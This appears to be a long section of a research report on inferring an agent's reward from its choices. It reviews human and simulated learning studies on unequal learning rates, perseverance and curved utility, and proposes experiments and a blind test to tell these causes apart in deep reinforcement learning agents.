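Suppose someone presses the left of two buttons three times in a row, winning 1 point the first time and losing 1 the second. Both buttons have an estimated value of 0 at the start, and the softmax temperature is 0.5. A learner with a learning rate of 0.3 for both positive and negative prediction errors values the left button at 0.3 after the win and at −0.09 after the loss. It presses left with probability 0.50, then 0.65, then 0.46. The product of these probabilities, 0.15, is the likelihood of the three choices under this rule.

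A learner with a rate of 0.6 for good surprises and 0 for bad ones values the left button at 0.6 after the win and keeps that value after the loss. The likelihood of the record under this second rule is 0.50 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.30, twice its likelihood under the first.

With a real record, a computer adjusts each rule's learning rates and temperature to maximize the likelihood. A rule with two learning rates includes the one-rate rule as a special case, so its best fit can't be worse than the one-rate rule's. Researchers therefore accept an extra parameter only if it improves the fit enough, which in one common test means making the record about seven times as likely.

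Model comparison can identify only the best of the rules that researchers thought to include. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model propose hundreds of rules for a task in which 386 people chose among three options. In all five searches that didn't start from the rule with unequal learning rates, the best candidate predicted new participants' choices better than that rule did. They also warn that a good fit doesn't show that the fitted parameters are right, because different parameter values can give the same predictions.

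### Reward scale and temperature

When the temperature is unknown, a softmax agent's choices determine the differences between its value estimates only up to scale, even with a full learning record. If every reward doubles, every prediction error doubles, and so does every estimate that started at 0. Doubling the temperature as well leaves every choice probability the same. This also holds when positive and negative prediction errors have different learning rates, because doubling an error doesn't change its sign.

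The scale alone isn't a problem here, but the same kind of ambiguity completely hides reward weighting in a one-step task with only two possible rewards. Suppose a win gives 1 point, a loss takes 1 away, and the agent counts wins double. Its weighted rewards are 2 and −1, which is the same as multiplying both original rewards by 1.5 and adding 0.5. A lower temperature has the same effect as the multiplication, and lower starting values have the same effect as the addition. An observer who knows neither the temperature nor the starting values therefore needs a task with at least three different rewards to detect reward weighting.

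### Sixteen people and five slot machines

*Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment mentioned at the start, which used three payment amounts: 0, 20 and 40 cents. Sixteen people played five coloured slot machines for money. One machine always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20 and two always paid nothing. The fifth paid 40 cents or nothing with equal probability. Participants had to learn what each machine paid by playing.

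The main part had 234 trials. In 30 of them, people chose between the sure 20 cents and the gamble, which had the same average payoff. In others, one machine was clearly better, and by the last session people picked it 95% of the time. Forced trials offered only one machine. The team arranged the gamble's payments so that every eight plays included four wins, which kept luck from differing much between participants.

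Niv and colleagues compared a standard rule, a curved-utility rule and an unequal-rates rule. Curved utility means 40 cents can count for more or less than twice as much as 20.

Curved utility and unequal learning rates can both explain why someone prefers the sure 20 cents, but they predict different choices between sure payments, so those choices help to show why someone avoids a gamble. Suppose a person values the gamble at 15 cents and has a temperature of 5 cents, so that they choose the sure 20 cents 73% of the time. Under the curved-utility rule, 40 cents must count as only 30, so the person picks a sure 40 cents over a sure 20 in 88% of trials. Under the unequal-rates rule, the learning rate for bad surprises is five thirds as high as the rate for good ones. The sure payments keep their true values once learned, so the person picks the 40 cents 98% of the time.

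Most participants preferred the sure 20 cents and a few preferred the gamble. Adding a second learning rate improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter for 14 of the 16 people, while adding a curved utility did so for only 6. The model with two learning rates fitted better than the one with curved utility for all but one person. This is good evidence against the reward weighting that was tested. Because the task had only three payments, a single parameter for the value of 40 cents can represent nearly any increasing utility curve, so a more flexible curve wouldn't have helped much.

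Even the standard rule produces some caution, because a learner that has had bad luck with the gamble plays it less. The forced trials weakened this caution by making people play the gamble anyway. This effect also can't explain why some people sought risk.

### What the brain scans added

Niv and colleagues also scanned participants' brains during the task, looking at the nucleus accumbens, a region where activity tends to follow prediction errors. When a machine appears, the prediction error equals the value the person has learned for it, so the scans gave an estimate of each value that didn't come from choices. The team took these estimates only from forced trials, because in free choices people pick the machines they currently value more.

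The three rules predict different scan results. Under the standard rule, the gamble and the sure 20 cents should have similar values. Under the curved-utility rule, a cautious person's response to a sure 40 cents should be less than twice the response to a sure 20. Under the unequal-rates rule, the gamble's value should differ from that of the sure 20 cents in line with the person's choices, while the values of sure payments stay in proportion. The team found that the neural value of the gamble varied with each person's caution, and that curvature in the values of sure payments didn't fully explain this relationship.

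But the scans can't determine the learning rates precisely. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, found that even large errors in an assumed learning rate hardly change the results of these scans. The equivalent for a deep agent would be reading its value network's outputs, which is far more precise than a scan but isn't possible for an observer who sees only choices.

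### People who repeat themselves

In the three presses at the start of this section, the person kept pressing left after a loss. Unequal learning rates explain this, but so does perseverance, a tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcomes. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, add it to the softmax rule as a second term:

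log odds of left = [Q(left) − Q(right)]/τ + φ · [C(left) − C(right)]

Here φ is the strength of the tendency and C is a trace of past choices. After each press, the trace of the chosen button moves towards 1 and the other trace moves towards 0. If the traces move all the way, only the last choice matters, but if they move part of the way, older choices matter too.

With a φ of 0.6 and only the last choice counting, the learner with a single rate of 0.3 presses left again 77% of the time after a win on the first press and 50% of the time after a loss. These are exactly the same probabilities as for the learner with rates of 0.6 and 0. Adding φ raises the likelihood of the three presses under the single-rate rule from 0.15 to 0.23, which removes more than half of the two-rate rule's lead.

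In 2018 Katahira simulated learners with perseverance and equal learning rates for good and bad surprises, then fitted their choices with a rule that allowed unequal rates but left out perseverance. The fits wrongly gave a higher rate for good surprises, a pattern researchers call a positivity bias when they find it in people.

He also proposed a test that doesn't depend on a particular formula for the values. It relies on the effect of one outcome depending on the outcomes around it when the rates are unequal. The table shows the log odds of a third press of the left button after two presses, for three learners that behave identically after one press. The last learner has a single rate of 0.3 and no perseverance, but its reward is 2 for a win and 0 for a loss.

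| First two outcomes | Rates of 0.6 and 0 | Equal rates, perseverance | Equal rates, changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 1.68 | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| Loss, win | 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Win, loss | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Loss, loss | 0.00 | −0.42 | 0.00 |

For both learners with equal rates, winning instead of losing on the first press adds 0.84 to the log odds, whatever happens on the second press. For the learner with unequal rates, it adds 0.48 if the second press wins and 1.20 if it loses.

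Katahira designed the test to separate unequal learning rates from perseverance, but the last column shows that it also bears on reward weighting. With a single learning rate, an estimate is a weighted sum of past rewards. If each reward depends only on the payment, the effect of one outcome on the estimate cannot depend on another outcome. Finding such a dependence is therefore evidence against both perseverance and reward weighting as explanations, even with only two payments. The test assumes that the agent chooses by softmax, since another choice rule could create or hide the dependence. A learning rate that rises after large surprises of either sign could also produce the dependence.

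### Fitting the old data again

Sugawara and Katahira first tested a hybrid rule, with both unequal learning rates and perseverance, on simulated learners. Fitting a rule with only unequal rates to perseverant learners produced a false positivity bias, while fitting one with only perseverance to learners with unequal rates produced a false tendency to repeat choices or, for pessimistic learners, to avoid repeating them. The hybrid rule recovered the true process in each case.

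They then ran an online experiment in which 143 people chose between pairs of symbols that won or lost 10 points. In one version, people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose. In the other, they also saw what the rejected symbol would have given them. People in such tasks often seem to learn more from good surprises about the chosen symbol and bad surprises about the rejected one. Researchers call this a confirmation bias because both kinds of surprise support the choice.

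The team also fitted its rules to an earlier experiment of this type by Palminteri's group and to Niv's data.

| Data | People | Unequal rates alone | Gradual perseverance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, chosen payment shown | 143 | Good surprises count more | No clear difference |
| Web, both payments shown | 143 | Confirming news counts more | No clear difference |
| Palminteri's group, chosen payment shown | 20 | Good surprises count more | No clear difference |
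| Palminteri's group, both payments shown | 20 | Confirming news counts more | Much weaker, still detectable |
| Niv's group | 16 | Bad surprises count more | Bad surprises still count more |

Katahira's model-neutral test showed no sign of unequal learning rates in the web data either. Palminteri's group had considered perseverance in its original analysis, but only the effect of the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira used that version on the web data, an apparently false asymmetry remained in both conditions. It disappeared only when they included the effect of older choices, so an observer whose correction for perseverance covers too few past choices may still see optimism that isn't there.

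Niv's result held up better. The fitted perseverance was close to zero, and the higher rate for bad surprises remained. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the forced trials may have weakened any influence of past choices. But in their comparison, the unequal-rates rule didn't fit Niv's data significantly better than the standard rule, and they didn't retest curved utility. The evidence for unequal rates in these 16 people is therefore weaker than it appeared from the original count of 14.

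Palminteri and colleagues still defend the asymmetry. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that fitted learning rates generally show it across tasks and species. Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, considered gradual perseverance as the rival explanation. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite a recent meta-analysis that detected both unequal updating and perseverance in people. Some asymmetry therefore seems to remain across studies after accounting for perseverance, although it nearly vanished in most of the data that Sugawara and Katahira examined. Any single estimate of the asymmetry from a learning rule without perseverance is probably too large.

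### A curved reward that passes for unequal rates

Perseverance is a habit of choice and has nothing to do with the reward. Reward weighting itself can also produce false evidence of unequal rates. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with a single learning rate whose reward for a payment R is

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

The formula comes from neuroscience, where it describes how neurons' responses level off as a signal gets stronger. With n above 1, the curve steepens over small payments and flattens over large ones, and σ sets where the change happens.

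With n = 2 and σ = 20, a sure payment of 20 is worth 0.50 and an even chance of 40 or nothing is worth 0.40, so the learner avoids the gamble. With σ = 60, they are worth 0.10 and 0.15, so it prefers the gamble. Louie simulated 50 such learners and fitted their choices with a rule that used unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises but took payments at face value. The rule fitted well, and the cautious learners appeared to have a higher rate for bad surprises. An observer would have concluded that their updates were pessimistic, although only their reward weighting was unusual.

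The mistake comes from leaving curved rewards out of the comparison, but Niv's group included them. With payments of 0, 20 and 40 cents, Louie's curve is one case of their curved-utility rule. Under Louie's curve, 40 cents counts 1.6 times as much as 20 if σ is 20, and about 3.1 times as much if σ is 60. The curved-utility rule lost the comparison for 15 of the 16 participants, so a fixed curve of this kind doesn't explain their choices well. Louie also discusses a version in which σ follows recent payments, so the reward for the same payment changes over time. Niv's rules don't cover that case.

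Risk preference may also change with each surprise. In *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) use a theory of the brain's reward system to predict that good surprises make people seek risk and bad ones make them avoid it. They also report behavioural evidence for this link. If a model keeps risk preference fixed, such shifts must be explained another way, for example by a different learning rate.

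### Caution that comes from sampling

A learner may come to avoid gambles even if its reward equals the payment and it weights good and bad surprises equally. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved this in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* for an epsilon-greedy agent that values each action at the average payment it has received from that action.

Suppose one button always pays 0 and the other pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. While the gamble's running total is above 0, its average is higher than the sure payment, so the agent plays it nearly every round and the total changes quickly. When the total falls below 0, the agent plays the gamble only when it picks a button at random. With a 1% chance of a random pick, it plays the gamble about once in 200 rounds, so the total stays below 0 for a very long time. If the chance stayed at 1%, the agent would rank the gamble first only about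 7% of the time in the long run.

The theorem covers an agent whose exploration fades to zero slowly enough that it never stops trying each action. The best action must give a sure payment, and each other action must have payments that follow a symmetric, continuous distribution or be a gamble of +1 or −1. Among actions with the same average payment, the agent then chooses the sure one with a probability that approaches 1.

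The proof follows the running total from the last time it crossed 0. A fair random walk stays above 0 for n plays with a probability of roughly 1/√(πn), which is about 6% for 100 plays and 0.6% for 10,000. As time goes on, the last crossing lies further in the past. To be above 0 now, the total would have to have stayed above 0 for a huge number of plays, so it is almost certainly below 0.

In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the agent was cautious even when payments weren't symmetric. When no action had a certain payment, the agent still preferred the one with less variable payments, but didn't choose it exclusively.

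This caution differs from a dislike of losses because it fades when the gamble pays more on average. In one simulation, the gamble's payments were spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, for an average of 0.1. The agent avoided the gamble for a long time, but under the conditions of the theorem it must eventually settle on it. An agent with accurate value estimates that counts losses 1.5 times as much as gains would refuse the same gamble forever.

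One of Haupt and Narayanan's two corrections divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action, so that rewards from unlikely choices count for more. With two actions that both average 0, one of which has a certain reward, the agent ends up choosing each half the time, provided the exploration rate falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. The theorem as printed lacks a minus sign in the exponent, but a later proposition has it. The correction failed in a simulation with a third action. Dividing by the full probability would remove the bias from the estimates, but in another simulation it made the agent seek risk.

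The second correction adds a bonus to the average when the agent chooses:

average payment + ρ · √(log t / N)

N is the number of times the agent has chosen the action. The bonus grows while the agent isn't choosing an action, so a run of low rewards can't make the agent avoid that action permanently. If ρ is large enough, the agent divides its choices equally among all the actions tied for the best average, however many there are. Adding this optimistic bonus makes an agent that otherwise looks cautious behave neutrally.

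An observer with the full record can avoid this mistake by fitting a rule that uses plain averages. Given the same bad payments as the agent, the rule reproduces the agent's caution without any risk aversion. Someone who saw only the late choices would have no reason to suspect bad luck.

### Language models at the slot machines

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to artificial learners in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model, play slot machines described in text. Each prompt listed the payments so far and asked for the next choice. The model's network didn't change between choices, so any learning came from the text in the prompt.

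In the first task, the model visited each of four casinos 24 times, and the team ran the task 50 times. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a larger difference than in people. In a second task, the prompt also gave the payment from the machine the model hadn't chosen. For that machine, bad surprises counted more than good ones. In a third task, some payments came from choices that "someone else" had made. A single learning rate was enough to fit the model's learning from those payments, while the rates for its own choices still differed, at 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones.

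Perseverance could explain much of this pattern. If the model tends to repeat its own choices, it would appear to learn more from outcomes that support them, but this tendency wouldn't affect what it learned from someone else's choices. Sugawara and Katahira's simulations produced this false confirmation bias when both payments were visible. The rules that Schubert's group compared had no perseverance term. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain the fitted rates, but add that experiments with people hadn't yet supported such an alternative. Sugawara and Katahira's reanalysis had already given some reason to doubt that claim.

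The team also trained small transformers by reinforcement learning on many random slot machines, then froze their weights and let them play new machines. Of the agents in the study, these were the most similar to the deep reinforcement learning agents this report covers, and they showed the same patterns. Because this kind of training is known to produce nearly optimal learners, the team concludes that learning more from good surprises may be rational in these tasks.

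The asymmetry may also come from fitting a rule with two constant rates, which can't directly express how an ideal learner behaves. Such a learner gives each new payment less weight as evidence builds up, and it keeps playing the machine that has done better so far. Under either explanation, the fitted asymmetry doesn't show that the agent overestimates its rewards, because an agent whose estimates are close to the best available can also appear optimistic by this measure.

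### What carries over to deep agents

The method needs choices recorded during learning, but most observers of a deep agent see only its finished policy. Agents with frozen weights that learn from their recent history, like Schubert's transformers, are an exception, because their choices still change with experience and an observer can collect a new record at any time. However, the fitted rates then describe how the agent learns during play and may be unrelated to the update that trained its network.

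For an agent such as DQN, the observer would have to record the agent during training, and even then couldn't calculate the likelihood with simple arithmetic. DQN learns from random samples of stored experience, and each update shifts the values of many screens at once, so its choices depend on samples that the observer doesn't see. The observer could instead train many copies under each rival rule and check which copies choose most like the agent, but this takes far more computing.

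Deep learning agents can produce the same misleading patterns. Designers often make an agent repeat each action for several frames, which looks like perseverance if the observer counts every frame as a separate choice. They also often clip or rescale rewards before the agent learns from them, which is a form of reward weighting and can look like unequal learning rates, as Louie's curve did. Katahira's test is somewhat less conclusive for these agents, because a network can make the effect of one outcome depend on another even if its update treats good and bad surprises alike.

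Researchers can build deep agents with a known reward and known learning rates, which they cannot do with people. They can then fit models to the agents' choices and check whether the results are correct, as Sugawara and Katahira did with simple simulated learners. No published study seems to have done this for deep agents while including both a curved reward and unequal learning rates as candidate explanations.

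## Experiments that could tell the causes apart

An observer can learn about the cause of an agent's leaning by changing the agent's circumstances and seeing how the leaning responds. The table gives the expected change in the leaning for each mechanism. Agents with weighted or curved rewards, unequal learning rates or maximisation bias start out favouring a noisy option. The agent that uses the lowest of several critics avoids that option, the agent that starts with optimistic values favours untried actions, and the pessimistic agent trained offline avoids rare ones.

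| Source of the leaning | More training | Copies of the noisy actions | More noise, same mean | All payments raised, or all doubled | More examples of the option | Reward replaced with plain payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains count more | Stays | Stays | Grows if payments include gains and losses | Raised: disappears once no payment is a loss. Doubled: stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Curved utility | Stays | Stays | Grows | Changes in at least one of the two | Stays | Disappears |
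| Unequal learning rates | Stays | Stays | Grows | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Maximisation bias | Weakens, but may persist in deep networks | Grows | Grows | Stays | Weakens | Stays |
| Lowest of several critics | Weakens if the agent keeps trying the option | Weakens | Grows | Stays | Weakens | Stays |
| Optimistic starting values | Disappears | Lasts longer | Stays | Weakens | Weakens | Returns, then disappears |
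| Offline pessimism (count penalty) | Stays | Stays | Stays | Raised: stays. Doubled: weakens | Weakens, may reverse | Stays |
| First observer who can run the test | History observer | Environment tester | Environment tester | Environment tester | Retrainer | Retrainer who can overwrite the reward |

The policy observer can't run any of these tests, and the history observer can only wait for the agent to train further. Each later observer can also run the earlier tests. Changing an offline agent's environment has no effect until someone records new data and retrains the agent.

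The predictions require the copies to come one step after the choice that the observer counts. Otherwise, a softmax agent would gamble more often simply because there were two gamble buttons. Each copy also has to get as many tries as the originals. In the stakes column, "stays" means that the agent switches between options at the same odds.

A tester who controls the environment can narrow down the causes by first removing the noise. If the agent's choices still lean towards optimism or pessimism, the cause may be its starting values, offline pessimism or a fixed bonus in the reward. If the leaning disappears, adding copies of an option can reveal maximisation bias, and changing the stakes can separate unequal learning rates from a curved or weighted reward. But perseverance and unlucky sampling can produce some of the same patterns, and adding copies may have little effect on a deep network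 that treats them alike.

### Replacing the reward

The last column separates reward weighting from the update mechanisms most directly. Replacing the reward with the plain payments and retraining the agent removes any weighting but leaves the learning rule unchanged. In the opening case, the agent that weighted gains by 1.2 would then value both the gamble and the sure point at 1, and choose the gamble half the time. The lopsided learner would still value the gamble at 1.1 and choose it 73% of the time.

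There are two exceptions. An entropy bonus is part of the reward as defined here, but programmers usually put it in the training algorithm, so replacing the reward code leaves it in place and it can look like a distorted update. The replacement does remove a shaping reward, so if an agent explored only because shaping made its starting values too high, the auditor would wrongly attribute the exploration to a preference.

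Few outsiders can replace an agent's reward, and an auditor who can may also be able to read it. But reading the reward doesn't show how far the agent's estimates are from the correct values, so the replacement test is still useful.

### When two distortions cancel out

An agent may have several distortions at once, and its choices depend only on their combined effect. Suppose a learner in Sutton and Barto's example averages the payments from eight noisy actions, as before, but also subtracts 1.42/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of tries. After 25 tries of each action, the overestimate and the penalty are both 0.28, so they cancel and the learner correctly values going left at −0.10.

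| Condition | Overestimate | Penalty | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 actions, 25 tries each | +0.28 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| 8 actions, 100 tries each | +0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| 16 actions, 25 tries each | +0.35 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
| 8 actions, 25 tries each, noise doubled | +0.57 | −0.28 | +0.18 |
| 8 actions, 25 tries each, no noise | 0 | −0.28 | −0.38 |

More data never reveals the penalty on this learner's estimates, because the penalty and the overestimate shrink at the same rate. Doubling the noise does reveal it, because only the overestimate doubles and the learner starts going left. If the 0.28 were instead a fixed deduction from the reward, more data would separate the two effects, because only the overestimate would shrink. After 100 tries of each action, the learner would then value going left at −0.24.

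Reward weighting can also cancel the effect of a distorted update. Suppose the learner whose learning rate is three times as high for good surprises as for bad ones also has a reward function that triples losses. An even chance of +1 or −1 then gives it rewards of 1 and −3. Its estimate settles at 0, where an upward step of 3 × 1 balances a downward step of 1 × 3. If the learner is greedy and the alternative is a sure 0, it makes the same choices as an accurate agent with no weighting, whatever the gamble's outcomes and odds.

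Raising every payment by 1 helps tell the causes apart because it leaves no losses to weight. The learner then values the gamble between 2 and 0 at 1.5 and prefers it to a sure 1. Replacing the learner's reward with the unweighted payments has a similar effect, because it then values the original gamble between 1 and -1 at 0.5. Doubling the stakes or training for longer doesn't help.

If an agent shows no leaning in one environment, that is therefore weak evidence that it is undistorted. If the effects add up, the observer needs at least as many informative tests as there are unknown effects, and the tests must change those effects in different proportions. Effects that interact, as in the second example, may require more tests.

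### Two savers who respond differently to extra money

An economic simulation shows how a second measurement can separate explanations that predict the same result for the first. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) modelled households that decide each quarter how much to spend and save, knowing they may lose their jobs. Each household learns by a form of Q-learning, using a neural network to estimate the future value of its savings. The networks' estimates start close to the correct values, so any later distortion comes from what the households experience.

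Kaplowitz compared these learners with a household that has pessimistic beliefs. It calculates its best plan exactly, but multiplies the probabilities of losing a job and of staying unemployed by 1.5, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. After a spell of unemployment, a learner with low savings spends less than an accurate household would. The pessimist spends less at every level of savings. Someone who looked only at how much they save could easily confuse the two.

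Extra income separates the learner from the pessimist, because the learner tends to spend a larger share of it than an accurate household would, and the pessimist a smaller share. Unemployment is a bad surprise that lowers the network's estimate of future value, most near the household's current savings and less at higher levels. This makes the value curve steeper, so an extra dollar of savings looks more valuable and the household spends less. The curve also bends more, so the value of each extra dollar falls faster as savings rise, and the household spends a larger share of a windfall.

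A simplified example from the same paper makes the two effects easier to see. It gives the future value of savings a′ as

g₀ + g₁ · a′ + g₂ · a′²

A household with an income of 1, savings of 1, 3% interest and a discount factor of 0.96 chooses its spending c so that 1/c = 0.96 · (g₁ + 2g₂ · a′). With g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −0.02, it spends 1.08 and would spend about 4% of a small windfall. With g₁ = 1.3 and g₂ = −0.05, it spends only 0.88 but would spend about 7% of the windfall.

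In the full simulation, unemployed learners that had begun with low savings spent 50% of a transfer, compared with 34% for those that had begun with high savings. These figures are similar to the 53% and 29% for real American households in 2020 that Kaplowitz set out to explain. The simulation did much worse at matching the lasting effect of unemployment on spending, producing an effect about a tenth of the size estimated from real households.

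The learners were thriftier only compared with others that had experienced less unemployment. Over the 50 simulated quarters, they spent more overall than accurate households. In one longer run, the systematic distortion had mostly disappeared by quarter 240, whereas a household with fixed pessimistic beliefs would stay thrifty. Longer training is therefore another way to tell learners from such households.

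Neither household in this comparison has an unusual reward. A more patient household, one that cares more about the future, would probably resemble the pessimist. With logarithmic utility and no income risk, a household spends a fraction 1 − γ of its total wealth, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.98 lowers both its usual spending and its spending from a windfall by a third. The windfall test can therefore tell the learner from a pessimist or a patient household, but it doesn't tell those two apart.

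### Learning a demonstrator's biases from data

In the studies closest to a full test, researchers try to infer a reward while learning something about the agent's biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, then searched for the reward that would make this network reproduce a demonstrator's choices (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*).

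The team assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They needed one more assumption and tried two alternatives. The first was that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks, so it can learn the planner from those tasks. The second was that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusts its planner and the inferred rewards together.

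The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal and five were biased, and each also had a noisy version. The overconfident demonstrator is the closest to an optimistic learner, although its error is in its beliefs. It overestimates the probability of a move's most likely result.

The table gives the reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

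| How the observer models the demonstrator | All 12 demonstrators | Overconfident | Overconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Network trained to choose by softmax | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Planner learned, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Planner learned, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
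| Near-exact optimal planner, no network | 71.9 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner gave the best average results. But for the overconfident demonstrator without noise, ignoring the bias and using a near-exact planner worked better than learning the bias with a network. Shah and colleagues attribute results like this to the network's inaccurate planning. They also suggest that an observer can score well in these grids just by finding the best square, so a high score doesn't show that the observer identified the bias.

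When the team moved the walls and kept the rewards, the method without an optimal start predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other method. The method with an optimal start predicted 64%. But the rewards inferred without the optimal start were almost worthless, because the method could pair a wrong reward with a planner that made up for the error. An observer can therefore predict an agent's choices in a changed environment and still be wrong about what causes them.

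### Inferring rewards from agents that are still learning

Another group of studies uses the learning history. Ramponi and colleagues, whose method assumes that each policy update follows the gradient of expected reward, also estimated the learning rates. They first fitted a policy to the choices from each stage of learning. They then looked for reward weights w and learning rates αₜ that explained the changes between stages:

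change in policy at step t = αₜ · Gₜ · w

Here Gₜ describes how changing the policy would change the amount of each known feature the agent collects, such as time spent in a particular area. The fit depends only on the product of αₜ and w, so doubling every weight and halving every learning rate leaves it unchanged. The team therefore rescaled the weights before comparing them with the true ones.

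In a small grid, the method recovered the weights of five areas from a single learning step when the gradient estimate was accurate, and needed more steps when it was noisy. It also worked when the learner used ordinary Q-learning. The method was then applied to deep agents learning to control two simulated robots. New agents trained on the inferred rewards did well under the true rewards, although they took longer to learn one of the tasks.

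These are the closest results on deep agents, but they don't separate value updates from reward weighting. The inferred learning rate measures the size of a whole update, whether the surprise was good or bad. The method would have to attribute a learner's optimism to the reward weights or fit the history poorly.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a learner's history can reveal more about its preferences than an accurate agent's choices can. In one example, two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. Neither button is better, so an accurate agent's presses don't reveal which fruit it prefers. But if a learner gets an apple and then presses the same button more often, its presses reveal that it likes apples.

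They also built four rewards that differed only by shaping, so an accurate softmax agent would behave identically under all of them. An observer became almost certain which reward was the true one after watching a learner with a temperature of 0.2 run through the task 500 times. The observer knew the learning rule, and it could identify the reward only because it also knew that all estimates started at 0. By Wiewiora's result, suitable starting values could make the other rewards fit the same history, provided the shaping was correct at the end of each run.

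In a grid with 25 possible rewards, Giles and Chan tested observers who made wrong assumptions about how an agent learns. An observer who treated a learner as an agent with a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the initial 4%, even after 181 runs. Getting a detail of the learning rule wrong did less harm. When the learner mixed one-step targets and full returns equally, observers who assumed quite different mixtures still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Giles and Chan didn't test learners that treat good and bad surprises differently.

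A 2026 successor, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues), studies the limits of what an observer can learn from states and actions without seeing rewards. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy eventually vanishes, the observer can infer the best action but has no general guarantee of learning how much better it is. The paper also proves that, in a one-step task, the frequency of the learner's choices can reveal the rewards if the learner chooses by softmax with a known temperature and the observer knows the sum of the rewards. This proof assumes that the learner's estimates converge to the correct values, which excludes lasting optimism or pessimism.

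### Letting a program choose the tests

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of experiments. It fits several small, interpretable neural networks to an agent's past choices, each a different guess about the agent's learning rule. It then searches for the sequence of rewards for which the networks' predictions differ most, runs that experiment on the agent, and fits new networks to the old and new choices together.

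The team tested this on a Q-learner and on an agent with a separate actor and critic. In eight runs for each agent, the program reached similar accuracy to random payment sequences with a fifth to a tenth as many experiments. It often recovered which internal variables the agent used and how they affected each other. Its experiments also had features that researchers might not think of. For example, to distinguish a learning rate of 0.2 from one of 0.05, the program alternated long periods in which different buttons paid, and left out one payment in the middle of a rewarded period. This omission appeared in all ten repetitions of the search.

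This is the closest existing work to the test needed here, but every reward in it was 0 or 1, and two amounts are usually too few to detect reward weighting. Researchers could repeat the search with three or more amounts to look for experiments in which a curved reward and unequal learning rates predict different choices. No published study seems to have run such a search with deep agents, or to have tested all the causes in the opening table on them.

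### A blind test on deep agents

Such a study could train deep agents with known rewards and known update rules, then ask an observer to work out the cause of each agent's leaning. Three rewards (plain payments, extra weight on gains and a curved utility) and six rules (an accurate reference and the five mechanisms) make 18 combinations. Training each combination with 20 random seeds gives 360 agents. Retraining each agent under five changed conditions brings the total to 2,160 training runs, so the tasks would have to be small.

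The researchers can't assume that the reference agent's value estimates are accurate, since van Hasselt's group found that an ordinary DQN overestimated its values in Atari games. They should compare each agent's estimates with the rewards it goes on to collect under its own reward function. The important errors are those that make the estimates favour one option over another by too much. If an agent with an optimistic rule has accurate estimates, they should record that and not count it as optimistic.

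Researchers should also adjust the strength of each reward and update rule until the agents make nearly the same choices in a starting environment. Otherwise the observer might recognise a mechanism just from how strongly it affects behaviour. The collection should include agents with two causes, including some in which the effects of the two causes cancel out.

The observer sees the payments and choices but not the rewards, value estimates or code. It should be a program or a person following a fixed procedure. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched learning agents made 264 statements about them, only 18 of which were about how the agents updated what they had learned. The researchers should finalize the procedure on one set of agents, then test it on new ones with different seeds and different strengths of each mechanism. Repeating the test with the access each of the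 four observers has would show how much each kind adds.

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the true causes with the observer's verdicts, including "both" and "can't tell". It shows wrong verdicts as well as correct ones. For example, an observer might correctly identify 18 of 20 agents with unequal learning rates but still be poor at telling the two causes apart, because it gave the same verdict to 15 of 20 agents with curved utility.

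Each training run counts as one case, however many choices the observer records from it. With 100 separately trained agents and two equally common causes, an observer who guesses at random gets between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time. A score of 58 would therefore be poor evidence that the observer can tell the causes apart.

The test also needs pairs of agents that no observer should be able to tell apart. For example, one agent could have a fixed term b in its update while its twin has the same b in its reward, as in the earlier proof. If an observer who can't see the reward code does better than chance on such pairs, information about the agents is leaking in some other way.

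### What would count against identifiability

A poor confusion matrix could mean that the observer's method is weak or that it has too few choices to work with, so the researchers should collect more data and try several methods. If accuracy for a pair of causes stays near chance even then, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that choices alone can't tell them apart.

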